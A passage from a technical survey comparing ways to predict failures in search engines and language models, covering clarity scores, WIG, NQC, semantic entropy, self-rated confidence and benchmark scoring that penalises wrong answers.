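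Combining the ratings helped only when a method learned how to weight them. A plain average of all seven was worse than confidence alone. Gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees, raised AUROC on the hard questions by 0.107 for the proprietary models and 0.169 for the open ones. Like the Queens College regression, it has to learn from questions with known results.

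Effort also had the lowest calibration error, but this is harder to interpret. An effort rating of 3 out of 10 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right, so the team had to convert the ratings into probabilities. The team also found that pleasantness looked well calibrated only because its values stayed close to the average.

It is unclear why reported effort predicts failure. It was most informative on tasks that need reasoning, while confidence and ability were more informative on factual recall, where a wrong answer takes no more work than a right one. Two findings suggest that effort reports reflect more than learned knowledge of which kinds of question are usually hard. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, and effort still predicted failure after the team controlled for the length of the question and an outside rating of its difficulty. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave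 open whether the models observe anything about their own workings.

The team then tested whether models could use such judgments to decline questions. It gave six models the hard questions again and let them refuse to answer, in some cases after first considering their confidence, effort or ability. The table gives each model's accuracy, as a percentage, on the questions it chose to answer.

| Model | Must answer | May decline | Considers confidence | Considers effort | Considers all three |
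|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Claude | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| Llama 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Claude gained the most from considering effort, but even at its best it was wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer. Gemini hardly gained. The ratings it gave before answering helped predict which questions it would get wrong, but it didn't decline those questions.

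### Scoring that rewards a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess when they could decline because most benchmarks reward guessing. Some errors are hard to avoid in the first stage of training. For example, if a person's birthday appears only once in the training text, the model can't work it out from other birthdays. These errors persist, they argue, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns none, so a developer who wants a high score should train the model to always guess.

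Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and take off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point. At 0.9 it costs nine, which is the scheme described earlier that Wei and colleagues discussed. Kalai's team wants the main benchmarks to adopt such scoring, because a few separate tests of honesty would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

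OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one scores −4.

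This resembles NIST's complaint about MAP. In both cases the usual average hides failures, so developers aiming for a high average have little reason to prevent them. But the geometric mean gives no credit for recognising a failure. A search engine that returned nothing and warned the user would get an AP of zero, the same as one that returned a thousand irrelevant documents. NIST scored predictions separately, while Kalai's scheme scores the answer and the decision to give it with one number.

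Putting them together can favor a useless model. One that declined every question would score 0 and beat both OpenAI models. The result also depends on the threshold, and a student checking a date can accept more errors than a doctor checking a dose. A penalty doesn't help by itself if a model has no way to identify its wrong answers. It is more promising in a case like Gemini's, where the ratings gave some indication of which answers were wrong but the model didn't use it.

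Some benchmarks already penalise wrong answers. Omniscience, one of the hard tasks that Bhattacharyya's team used, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. When the company Artificial Analysis released it in November 2025, only three of the tested models scored above zero.

### Predictions made before the marking

Nobody seems to run an equivalent of the Robust track for language models, in which competing teams would submit predictions of their models' errors on new questions before anyone had the answers. SimpleQA and similar benchmarks can collect a model's confidence before marking its answer, but the reference answers already exist. If they are public, developers can tune their methods on them, as Robust track entrants could with the 200 old topics. The Queens College run's fall from 0.533 to 0.211 shows how much such tuning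 can inflate a result.

Forecasting contests come closer to testing whether models can predict their own errors. They score the probabilities that models give for future events, so the answers can't have leaked into the training data. But they don't show whether a model can identify which of its calculations or answers about known facts are wrong.

NIST had already run a similar test on an earlier kind of question answering software. In TREC's 2002 question answering track, systems gave one answer to each question and ranked their answers by confidence. NIST noted two years later that some of those systems were much better than others at predicting which of their answers were right.

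## Whether the results agree with each other: the clarity score and semantic entropy

Another way to predict failure is to check whether a system's results agree with each other. If the top ten documents cover ten different subjects, or a language model gives several different answers to one factual question, something has probably gone wrong. The best-known measure of this agreement in search is the clarity score, and its closest counterpart for language models is semantic entropy.

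### Comparing the results with the collection

Cronen-Townsend and colleagues studied the clarity score in the same 2002 paper that tested average IDF. Their example is a soccer fan who types "World Cup" into an engine that searches news articles from 1988. Most of the articles that use those words often are about chess tournaments, so the fan gets mainly chess, with some soccer mixed in. Mixed results like these use a wide range of words, so their overall vocabulary is closer to that of the whole collection. The clarity score measures how far the two vocabularies differ:

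1. For each document that contains a query word, the method estimates how probable every word is in that document. It takes 60% of the estimate from the document and 40% from the whole collection, so that no word gets a probability of zero.
2. It multiplies together the probabilities of the query's words. Documents that use those words often get a high product. The method rescales the products to add up to 1 and uses them as weights.
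3. It takes the weighted average of the word probabilities over up to 500 documents. The result, P(w|Q), is how probable word w is in text that matches the query. The paper calls this a query language model, but it is only a list of words with probabilities and can't answer questions.
4. It compares P(w|Q) with P(w|C), the word's share of the whole collection, and adds up the result over all words:

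clarity = Σ P(w|Q) × log₂( P(w|Q) / P(w|C) )

This quantity is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits. It is zero if the results use words exactly as the collection does, and it is high if some words are much more common in the results. Here is an invented example in which "soccer" and "chess" each make up 1% of the collection, and all other words keep their usual proportions to each other:

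| Results | "soccer" | "chess" | Other words | Clarity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the collection | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0 |
| Half soccer, half chess | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.12 |
| All soccer | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.17 |
| All chess | 1% | 9% | 90% | 0.17 |

The mixed list scores lower than the lists about one sport. But the all-chess list, which is useless to the soccer fan, scores as high as the all-soccer list.

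One could instead calculate the plain entropy of P(w|Q), which measures how evenly the probability is spread over words. Cronen-Townsend and Croft (2002) explain in *Quantifying Query Ambiguity* that generic words would then make large and erratic contributions. Comparing the results with the collection removes most of this effect, because generic words are about equally common in both.

The 2002 papers compare two queries that people wrote for the same TREC topic. One asks for predictions of changes in the prime lending rate and has a clarity score of 2.85 bits. The word "bank" contributes most to that score. It isn't in the query but is common in the documents that match it. The other query, "What adjustments should be made once federal action occurs?", scores only 0.37 bits. Its top contributors include "adjust", "land" and "hyundai", which have little to do with each other.

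In one set of queries containing the word "train", the clarity score rises as the query gets longer, provided the words fit the same sense. "Train" alone scores 0.33, "train dog" and "railroad train" each score about 0.7, and "obedience train dog" and "railroad train caboose" score between 1.4 and 2.5. "Railroad train dog" also has three words, but it mixes the two senses and scores only 0.67.

The score can also detect specific queries made of ordinary words, which IDF can't. "Sick building syndrome" had the fifth-highest clarity of the 50 TREC-7 queries, because the documents that contain all three words share a distinctive vocabulary.

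### How well clarity predicted search quality

Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft (2006), in *Precision prediction based on ranked list coherence*, explain why similar results should be good results. If the top documents are all very different, usually at most one can be relevant. If they are similar, either many are relevant or none are, and many is more likely because the engine chose them using the query. The argument is weaker when someone wants a single page, such as a company's home page, because a list of similar documents can contain at most one right result.

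The table gives Spearman correlations with AP. The 2006 version estimates the word probabilities differently and predicts the results of a different version of the search engine.

| Queries | Average IDF | Clarity, 2002 | Clarity, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press articles (100) | 0.409 | 0.368 | not given |
| TREC-4 (50) | 0.298 | 0.490 | 0.49 |
| TREC-5 (50) | 0.289 | 0.459 | 0.46 |
| TREC-7 (50) | 0.467 | 0.577 | 0.64 |
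| TREC-8 (50) | 0.474 | 0.494 | 0.61 |
| Many wordings of 50 topics (1,804) | 0.025 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Clarity beat average IDF on every set except the first, with the largest advantage on the 1,804 queries. The 2006 figures may be slightly too high, because the team chose its settings after trying them on the same collections. The table also leaves out a bad result for the original version, a correlation of only 0.18 on 100 queries from the first three TREC evaluations. The revision raised it to 0.50.

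When Cronen-Townsend and colleagues (2006) calculated clarity from only the query's own words, the correlation on the 1,804 queries hardly changed (0.53 instead of 0.54), and on most other collections it went up. So the score may depend less on whether the documents share a subject than on how much more often than usual they contain the query's words.

A search engine that warns users also needs a cut-off for low scores. The 2002 paper sets one without relevance judgments. It scores random single words from the collection as if they were queries, and treats a real query as clear if the query scores higher than 80% of them. On the TREC-7 and TREC-8 queries, this gave a cut-off of 1.21, close to the 1.09 that best separated the better half of the queries from the worse half. On TREC-4 it gave 0.95, but the best value was 1.49.

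### Clear queries for the wrong thing

When Cronen-Townsend and colleagues compared only different wordings of the same topic, the correlation fell to an average of 0.247, with a spread of 0.244 between topics, and was negative for a few. Average IDF reached 0.220 on the same test, so most of clarity's advantage on the 1,804 queries came from comparing different topics.

One topic on which clarity did badly was the long-term financial health of the telecommunications company MCI. The queries "Future of MCI" and "MCI's profit" had low clarity but found relevant documents, while "Multiport Communications Interface" had high clarity and an AP of zero. A program, or less likely a person, had apparently expanded the company's name as if it were a technical abbreviation, so the engine found documents that were similar to each other but unrelated to the company.

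The team says this isn't the method's fault, because the query is a clear request for something else. That is true, but a user who wanted to know about the company would have got useless results and no warning. The calculation uses only the query and the documents, so what the user wanted can't affect the score.

Sensible queries can fail in the same way. "Postmenopausal estrogen Britain" had the second-highest clarity of the TREC-7 queries, at 2.08, but its AP in the 2006 tests was close to zero. "Supercritical fluids" had slightly lower clarity in those tests and an AP of nearly 0.9.

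The 2006 paper also tried the clarity score on factual questions, which are closer to what people ask language models. The system returned short passages instead of documents, and the score did much worse. Its correlations on three years of TREC questions were 0.225, 0.196 and 0.148, even though the team had tuned some settings on the test questions. The team found it hard to imagine using such weak correlations for prediction. For "What is Poe's birthplace?", for example, the system found similar passages, but none contained the answer.

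### Grouping a model's answers by meaning

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so counting the different strings it produces isn't enough to tell whether its answers agree. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy of these three strings is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". But the first two strings mean the same thing. Adding their probabilities gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

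The fullest test of the idea is in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The method works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with enough randomness in its choice of tokens for the answers to differ. It also answers once with almost no randomness, and this is the answer whose correctness the method tries to predict.
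2. A language model compares the ten answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. The method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If it has no access to probabilities, it uses each group's share of the ten answers.
4. It calculates the entropy over the groups, where p(c) is the probability of group c:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

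If ten answers split by meaning into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the semantic entropy is about 1.03 nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. If all ten mean different things, it is about 2.30. If all ten mean the same thing, it is 0, even if they are all wrong.

The grouping can go wrong too. When Farquhar's team asked a model for the launch date of a British television service, some answers gave only the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. All the answers were correct, but the method put the two kinds in different groups and treated the model as uncertain.

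The original results were good for their time. Kuhn and colleagues tested a model with 30 billion parameters and got an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a passage the model could read. On the trivia questions, ten answers averaged 1.89 different meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

Farquhar and colleagues then tested 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states.

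How much the answers vary also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Kuhn's team got the best predictions at a temperature of 0.5, because lower values gave too little variety and higher ones gave too many bad answers. Sampling settings may also partly explain the disagreement in an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026). A very small model gave the wrong option, D, on a multiple-choice question with almost no uncertainty in its token probabilities, but five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C. If the model had been almost certain of D, all five samples at an ordinary temperature would nearly always have been D.

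### Models that repeat the same wrong answer

Farquhar's team designed semantic entropy to detect what it calls confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked which protein a cancer drug targets, a model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes the wrong one. The team excluded errors that a model makes consistently, such as common misconceptions learned from its training data. In a University of Oxford news release (2024), Farquhar said of consistent mistakes that "this new method won't catch that".

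Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such mistakes are. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

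Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This was almost inevitable because the team had selected these errors for their lack of variation. More surprisingly, other methods also did worse on them. P(True) fell from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75. Even probes trained on the same kind of question did worse in every comparison, though their AUROCs of 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent errors were still much higher than semantic entropy's.

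Semantic entropy does especially poorly on questions about popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Wrong answers had a slightly higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

Repeated errors also occur in tasks where misconceptions play little part. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three language models had to select genes that met a statistical threshold. Each model selected nearly the same genes every time, but in some cases its selection shared no genes with that of a standard statistics program.

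*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a simpler measure, the share of 50 answers that matched the most common one. Participants in a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1 to questions from GPQA, which has difficult science questions with four options, and AIME, which has competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. The Spearman correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

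The full-size GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on the science questions but was no more accurate than the smaller "mini" version. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the most common answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but Ding found the same overconfidence in a smaller check of three newer Claude models.

### When agreement is evidence

Neither score measures correctness. Both measure coherence, which is evidence of correctness only if wrong results are less coherent than right ones. Let a be the chance that a model's answers agree when it is right, and b the chance that they agree when it is wrong. Then by Bayes' rule,

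odds of being right, given agreement = odds beforehand × a / b

Suppose that a model is right on 70% of questions, and that its answers agree with each other on 90% of the questions it gets right (a). If they agree on only 10% of the questions it gets wrong (b), agreement raises the chance that it is right to 95%. If b is 50%, the chance is 81%. If b is also 90%, the chance stays at 70%, so agreement is no evidence that the model is right. The same formula applies to search if a and b are the chances that good and bad result lists are coherent.

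We can calculate a, the chance of agreement when the answer is right, and b, the chance when it is wrong, from Ding's figures, counting 80% or more as agreement. For GPT-4.1 on the science questions, a was about 83% and b about 71%, so agreement raised the chance of being right only from 48% to 52%. For the mini version with instructions to reason step by step, a was about 73% and b about 39%, so agreement raised the chance from 58% to 72%. The mini version's answers agreed less often, but their agreement was better evidence that they were right.

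Whether wrong answers differ from each other depends partly on how many are possible. In all six of Ding's comparisons, agreement predicted correctness better on the mathematics problems, which have a thousand possible answers, than on the questions with four options. The two sets also differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the number of possible answers.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured scatter directly in *The Hot Mess of AI*. In most of their tests, they took at least 30 samples per question. They split the models' errors into bias, the tendency to make the same error every time, and variance, the variation between samples. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer. In a family of Qwen models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Their errors on the hardest questions tended to scatter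 more, though this trend was noisy.

This fits what Tan and colleagues found, because their trivia and science questions needed little reasoning. It suggests that checking for agreement works worst on short factual questions and better on problems that take many steps. But more scatter among errors isn't enough by itself, because if a model also reaches the right answer only some of the time, a falls along with b.

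### What semantic entropy leaves out

The clarity score compares the results with the whole collection, but semantic entropy uses only the model's answers to one question. Grouping the answers by meaning partly makes up for this, because it removes differences in wording that don't matter. But it can't show whether the model would have given the same answer to almost any question.

Suppose that a model chooses option C on 70% of all multiple-choice questions. If it chooses C ten times out of ten on a new question, the semantic entropy is 0, which suggests complete certainty. The clarity score divides a word's probability in the results by its probability in the whole collection. Dividing the model's rate of choosing C on this question by its usual rate gives log₂(1/0.7), or only 0.51 bits. If the model normally chose C on 10% of questions, the same ten answers would score 3.32 bits and be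 much stronger evidence of certainty. Ding shuffled the options and found that real models have this problem, with part of their agreement coming from the options' positions.

However, such a comparison would miss consistent errors about a particular subject. A model that always names the same wrong inventor for one machine, and rarely mentions that person otherwise, would score as high as if it were right. "Multiport Communications Interface" got a high clarity score for the same reason.

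Researchers have calculated a clarity score over rewordings of a prompt, but apparently nobody has published a test that compares a model's sampled answers with its usual answers to other questions. The closest attempt is probably *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which points out that entropy only compares an answer with the model's other possible answers. A model gives each possible token a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which removes the scores' overall level. For example, if there are only two options, raw scores of 12 and 8 give the same probabilities as 4 and 0. Ma's team suspected that low raw scores are a sign of unfamiliar material, so they used the raw scores instead of the probabilities.

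The team tested two models on trivia questions in English and Chinese. When all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, that shared answer was wrong for up to nearly half of the questions, depending on the data set. Semantic entropy is 0 in all these cases, so its AUROC was 0.50. The raw scores had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.67, so they contain some information that agreement doesn't provide, but not enough to identify most of the repeated errors.

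## Reading the system's own scores, and what happened when the systems changed

The clarity score and semantic entropy are both computed from the text of the results. A search engine also gives each document a score to rank it, and a language model gives each possible next token a probability before choosing one. Predictors that use only these numbers take almost no extra computation, because the system has already produced them.

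The most obvious predictor is the top document's score. Search researchers rarely use it alone because, as *On Coherence-based Predictors for Dense Query Performance Prediction* (2023) explains, scores from formulas such as BM25 vary with query length. BM25 adds up a contribution from each matching word, so a score of 12 might be good for a two-word query and bad for a ten-word one.

### Comparing the top scores with the collection's score

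Zhou (2007), in *Retrieval Performance Prediction and Document Quality*, solved this by joining all the documents in the collection into one very long document and scoring it for the same query. The result is roughly what an average document would get. Weighted information gain (WIG) is the gap between the top scores and this one. Leaving out the phrases that Zhou also matched, it is proportional to

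WIG = (average of the top k scores − the collection's score) / √(number of query words)

Zhou used the top five documents. Normalised query commitment (NQC), which Shtok, Kurland and Carmel introduced in 2009, uses the same collection score but measures how spread out the top scores are:

NQC = standard deviation of the top k scores / the collection's score

Here are two invented result lists, leaving out WIG's adjustment for query length:

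| Top five scores | Average | Standard deviation | Collection's score | WIG | NQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 5, 4, 3 | 6 | 2.61 | 4 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 6.4, 6.2, 6.0, 5.8, 5.6 | 6 | 0.28 | 4 | 2 | 0.07 |

WIG is the same for both lists because their average scores are equal. NQC is about nine times as high for the first list because a few of its documents score well above the rest.

*Predicting query performance by query-drift estimation* (2009) argues that a high standard deviation in the scores goes with less query drift, meaning less material in the top results that is unrelated to the query, and therefore with better results. *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (Chifu, Déjean and colleagues, 2025) describes NQC the other way round, with similar scores as the sign of a good query. But the 2025 paper's own figures support the original direction, since NQC had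 a correlation of +0.354 with search quality on its largest set of queries.

WIG is closely related to the clarity score, because Zhou showed that both add up logarithms of the same kind of ratio, a word's probability in the retrieved documents divided by its probability in the collection. Clarity covers the whole vocabulary, while WIG covers only the query's words and phrases. That fits the earlier finding that clarity predicted about as well when Cronen-Townsend's team calculated it from the query's words alone. On three TREC collections, WIG had linear correlations with average precision (AP) of 0.494, 0.432 and 0.456, compared with 0.335, 0.366 and 0.507 for clarity. WIG did worse than Zhou's other predictors when the queries were full sentences.

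### Comparing answers of different lengths

Language models have the same problem with length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls with every token the model adds. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean, which gives an average probability per token. (Perplexity is 1 divided by this average.) Here are three invented answers:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Whole answer | Average per token | Lowest token |
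|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sentence, evenly sure | ten at 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sentence with a doubtful date | nine at 0.99, one at 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.20 |

The whole-answer probability ranks the one-word answer first only because it is short. The average corrects for length, but in the third answer nine easy tokens raise the average even though the date, the only token that matters, has a low probability. The lowest token probability picks up the uncertainty about the date, but it would also give a low score to an answer in which the model only split its probability between two synonyms.

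Token entropy also accounts for the tokens the model didn't choose. At each position it is −Σ p ln p over all possible tokens, which can then be averaged over the answer. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.6. If one other token has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If forty other tokens have 0.01 each, it is 2.15 nats. Token entropy is the closest match to NQC, since both measure whether a few candidates stand out. The probability of the answer is more like WIG, which measures how high the chosen results score.

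None of these measures has an equivalent of the collection's score. Token probabilities are already relative to the other tokens at that position, but not to what the model usually produces. As with sampled answers, one could add that comparison by dividing the answer's probability by a baseline, such as its probability after a neutral prompt like "The answer is". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) used a similar ratio, but to choose between possible answers and not to predict errors.

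WIG uses the collection score to correct for differences between queries, such as length, that affect every document's score. The ratio instead uses the neutral prompt to correct for answers that are common whatever the question. The ratio would still miss a wrong answer that the model rarely gives to other questions.

### When search engines stopped matching words

WIG and NQC were designed for sparse retrieval, which ranks documents by weighted matches between their words and the query's. From about 2020, many researchers moved to dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns the query and each document into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. A dense engine can match "car" with "automobile". The 2012 journal version of the NQC paper, *Predicting query performance by query drift estimation*, had limited its argument to engines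 based on surface-level similarity between query and document, which gave researchers reason to doubt that the argument would apply to dense retrieval.

Faggioli, Formal and colleagues (2023), in *Query Performance Prediction for Neural IR*, tested this with 19 predictors, seven word-matching engines and seven neural ones. The neural engines were built on BERT, a language model from 2018. They included dense engines and SPLADE, which matches words but uses a neural network to choose and weight them. The researchers used the 249 news topics from the Robust track and 43 questions from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, in which engines search short web passages. They measured quality by nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the most relevant documents near the top. The table gives average linear correlations.

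| Queries and predictors | Word-matching engines | Neural engines |
|---|---|---|
| News topics, pre-retrieval | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| News topics, post-retrieval | 0.345 | 0.323 |
| Web questions, all predictors | 0.381 | 0.131 |

On the web questions, NQC's correlation was 0.62 for BM25 but only 0.03 for ColBERTv2, a neural engine that compares a separate vector for each token. WIG's fell from 0.48 to 0.30. With 43 questions, 0.30 is about the lowest correlation distinguishable from zero.

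Faggioli and colleagues attribute the difference between the two collections to training. The neural engines had learned from the web collection, so their rankings there depended on meaning, but they behaved more like word-matching engines on the news articles, which they had not been trained on. The team then picked out the 62 news topics on which the two kinds of engine differed most. On these topics, the kind of engine had six times as much effect on the prediction errors as it did on all 249, though it still explained less than 1% of the variation. Someone choosing between the engines would also most want predictions for these topics.

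A further test compared three versions of SPLADE that differed in how many extra words they added to documents. As SPLADE added more words, WIG's correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.33, which fits the explanation, but NQC's rose from 0.31 to 0.37, which does not.

Some of the drop on the web questions may have occurred simply because the neural engines were better. Their nDCG scores there were 0.64 to 0.75, compared with 0.37 to 0.49 for the others, and Hauff had already found that a predictor can look better on a worse engine. On the news topics, where most engines were closer in quality, the post-retrieval predictors did about equally well on both kinds of engine. But the difference in quality can't explain why the pre-retrieval predictors failed on the news topics too.

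### Whose scores the predictors were reading

The predictors in the 2023 results didn't use the dense engines' own scores. *Towards Query Performance Prediction for Neural Information Retrieval* (Faggioli, Formal and colleagues, 2023) explains why. WIG and NQC need a score for the whole collection treated as one document, which a neural engine can't compute because it can read at most a few thousand tokens at a time. The earlier study therefore used a word-matching formula to rescore the documents that the neural engine returned. NQC's 0.03 for ColBERTv2 is based on how well ColBERTv2's results match the query's words, so it doesn't show that ColBERTv2's own scores are uninformative.

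The follow-up paper proposes building a stand-in for the collection from the representations of its individual documents, and reports that predictors using it beat the existing ones in several settings. It also finds that the same pair of bell-shaped curves on a logarithmic scale, one for relevant documents and one for the rest, fits the scores well for both dense engines and the older kind.

In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) tested the engines' own scores on a much larger scale, with 11 engines and 28 sets of queries. They replaced the collection's score in NQC with the average of the top scores, which would give 0.43 and 0.05 for the two invented lists above. They also tested the plain gap between the first score and the 25th. A search counted as a success if at least one of the first 25 documents was relevant. The table gives AUROCs for the top score before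 the slash and for the gap after it.

| Engine | Ordinary queries | Queries about time | Queries that need reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.701 / 0.695 | 0.472 / 0.526 | 0.611 / 0.622 |
| BGE (dense) | 0.749 / 0.805 | 0.626 / 0.701 | 0.538 / 0.608 |
| Qwen (dense) | 0.698 / 0.787 | 0.536 / 0.661 | 0.571 / 0.653 |
| ReasonIR (dense, trained for reasoning) | 0.621 / 0.626 | 0.544 / 0.638 | 0.520 / 0.611 |

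The spread of a dense engine's scores predicts failure better than the top score does. A document about the right subject but the wrong year can score as high as a correct one. On hard queries, many such documents get similar scores, so the spread is small while the top score stays high. But the spread's AUROC on the reasoning queries is low, at 0.61 to 0.65, and the top score is an easy predictor to beat.

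For the dense engines, the choice of spread measure made little difference. On ordinary queries, the measures differed by at most 0.017, and the gap did about as well as NQC although it is not normalised. Normalisation made a larger difference for BM25, whose scores depend on query length. On the queries about time, the adapted NQC had an AUROC of 0.602 for BM25, compared with 0.526 for the gap.

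Other researchers still find neural scores hard to use. *Revisiting Query Variants* (2025) reports that NQC usually does poorly on neural engines because of how their scores are distributed. *RAQG-QPP* (2026) predicts the quality of a pipeline in which a neural model reorders BM25's results. Every method it tested predicted less accurately with the pipeline's own scores than with BM25's alone. The pipeline's scores came from a reranker, which may behave differently from the dense engines that Holdcroft's team tested.

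### Differences between collections

Chifu and colleagues asked whether predictors work across collections as well as across engines. They used four collections and six engines: BM25 and another word-matching formula, each with and without query expansion, plus SPLADE and ColBERT. The table shows each predictor's linear correlation with nDCG for BM25. Query feedback, a predictor from Zhou, builds a new query from the results and checks how many of the same documents the new query finds.

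| Predictor | News (249 queries) | Government sites (149) | Older web pages (99) | Web passages (97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQC | 0.354 | 0.380 | 0.067 | −0.010 |
| Standard deviation alone | 0.407 | 0.382 | 0.181 | −0.123 |
| Query feedback | 0.394 | 0.237 | 0.161 | 0.146 |

Across all the correlations, the collection explained about 41% of the variation and the engine about 2%. A predictor that works on news articles may therefore be useless on web pages, even with the same engine. Dividing by the collection's score didn't help NQC on the first three collections either.

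The engine's small share is partly due to the study's design. Four of the six engines were variants of word matching, and the team calculated NQC and WIG from BM25's scores even when predicting SPLADE or ColBERT. This led to an odd result on the web passages, where the standard deviation of BM25's scores correlated positively with SPLADE's quality (0.401) but negatively with BM25's own (−0.123).

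The share attributed to the collection may also be too high. The 97 queries on web passages come from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, so they include the 43 that Faggioli's team used. That team found a correlation of 0.62 between NQC and BM25's quality on those 43, while Chifu's team found −0.010 on all 97. The studies used different scoring formulas and versions of nDCG, and such choices may affect the correlation as much as the collection does.

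Chifu's team then tried to use the predictions to choose an engine for each news query. Applying a cut-off to one predictor rarely beat using the better engine for every query. Comparing the predictions for the two engines failed because it always chose the same engine. A classifier trained on half the queries and tested on the other half did best. The table gives average nDCG.

| Choice | First engine | Second engine | Best trained choice | Perfect choice |
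|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, or BM25 with expansion | 0.5106 | 0.5322 | 0.5325 | 0.5393 |
| BM25, or SPLADE | 0.5106 | 0.4517 | 0.5121 | 0.5476 |

In both cases the classifier achieved about 4% of the possible gain over the better engine. The first row is a weak test of the predictors because even a perfect choice would have added only 0.007. The second is a stronger test, with a possible gain of 0.037.

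### Training a predictor on known results

If fixed formulas don't carry over to a new engine, one could train a predictor for that engine. Early predictors such as NeuralQPP were neural networks trained from scratch, and later ones started from an existing language model. BERT-QPP, for example, fine-tunes BERT to predict search quality from the query and the first document returned.

Faggioli and colleagues trained BERT-QPP separately for each engine on queries from the web collection, but this did not make it predict well for neural engines. On the 43 web questions, its correlation averaged 0.423 for word-matching engines but only 0.045 for neural ones. The other post-retrieval predictors averaged 0.238 for neural engines.

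Predictors that use simpler information provide better evidence. The follow-up by Faggioli and colleagues includes MEM-QPP, which measures how similar a query is to the nearest query in the engine's own training data, on the theory that an engine does well on questions like those it has learned from. On the web questions, MEM-QPP raised the best correlation from 0.260 to 0.430 for SPLADE and from 0.290 to 0.397 for ColBERTv2. It also beat the older predictors on one of two dense engines. But its correlations were at most 0.158 on the news topics and 0.286 on a collection of medical papers, for which the engines had no training queries. On the medical papers, WIG reached between 0.381 and 0.724 for the same four engines, so the older predictors don't always fail on neural search.

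Combining several predictors can also recover some accuracy. Chifu's team fitted a linear regression to four of them, including NQC and WIG. For BM25 on the web passages, the combination reached a correlation of 0.364, although none of the four had a clear correlation on its own. For SPLADE on the same collection, the combination reached only 0.237, while query feedback alone reached 0.418.

All these methods need data that may not exist. MEM-QPP needs the queries the engine was trained on, and the web collection has more than 500,000 of them. BERT-QPP needs queries with known search quality, but Faggioli and colleagues point out that collections with enough queries for training often have only one labelled document per query. If an engine returns a different but equally good document, the result is wrongly scored as a failure. A language model could supply the missing labels, as in *Query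 Performance Prediction using Relevance Judgments Generated by Large Language Models* (2024), but this requires running the model on every document judged.

### When training changed what the probabilities meant

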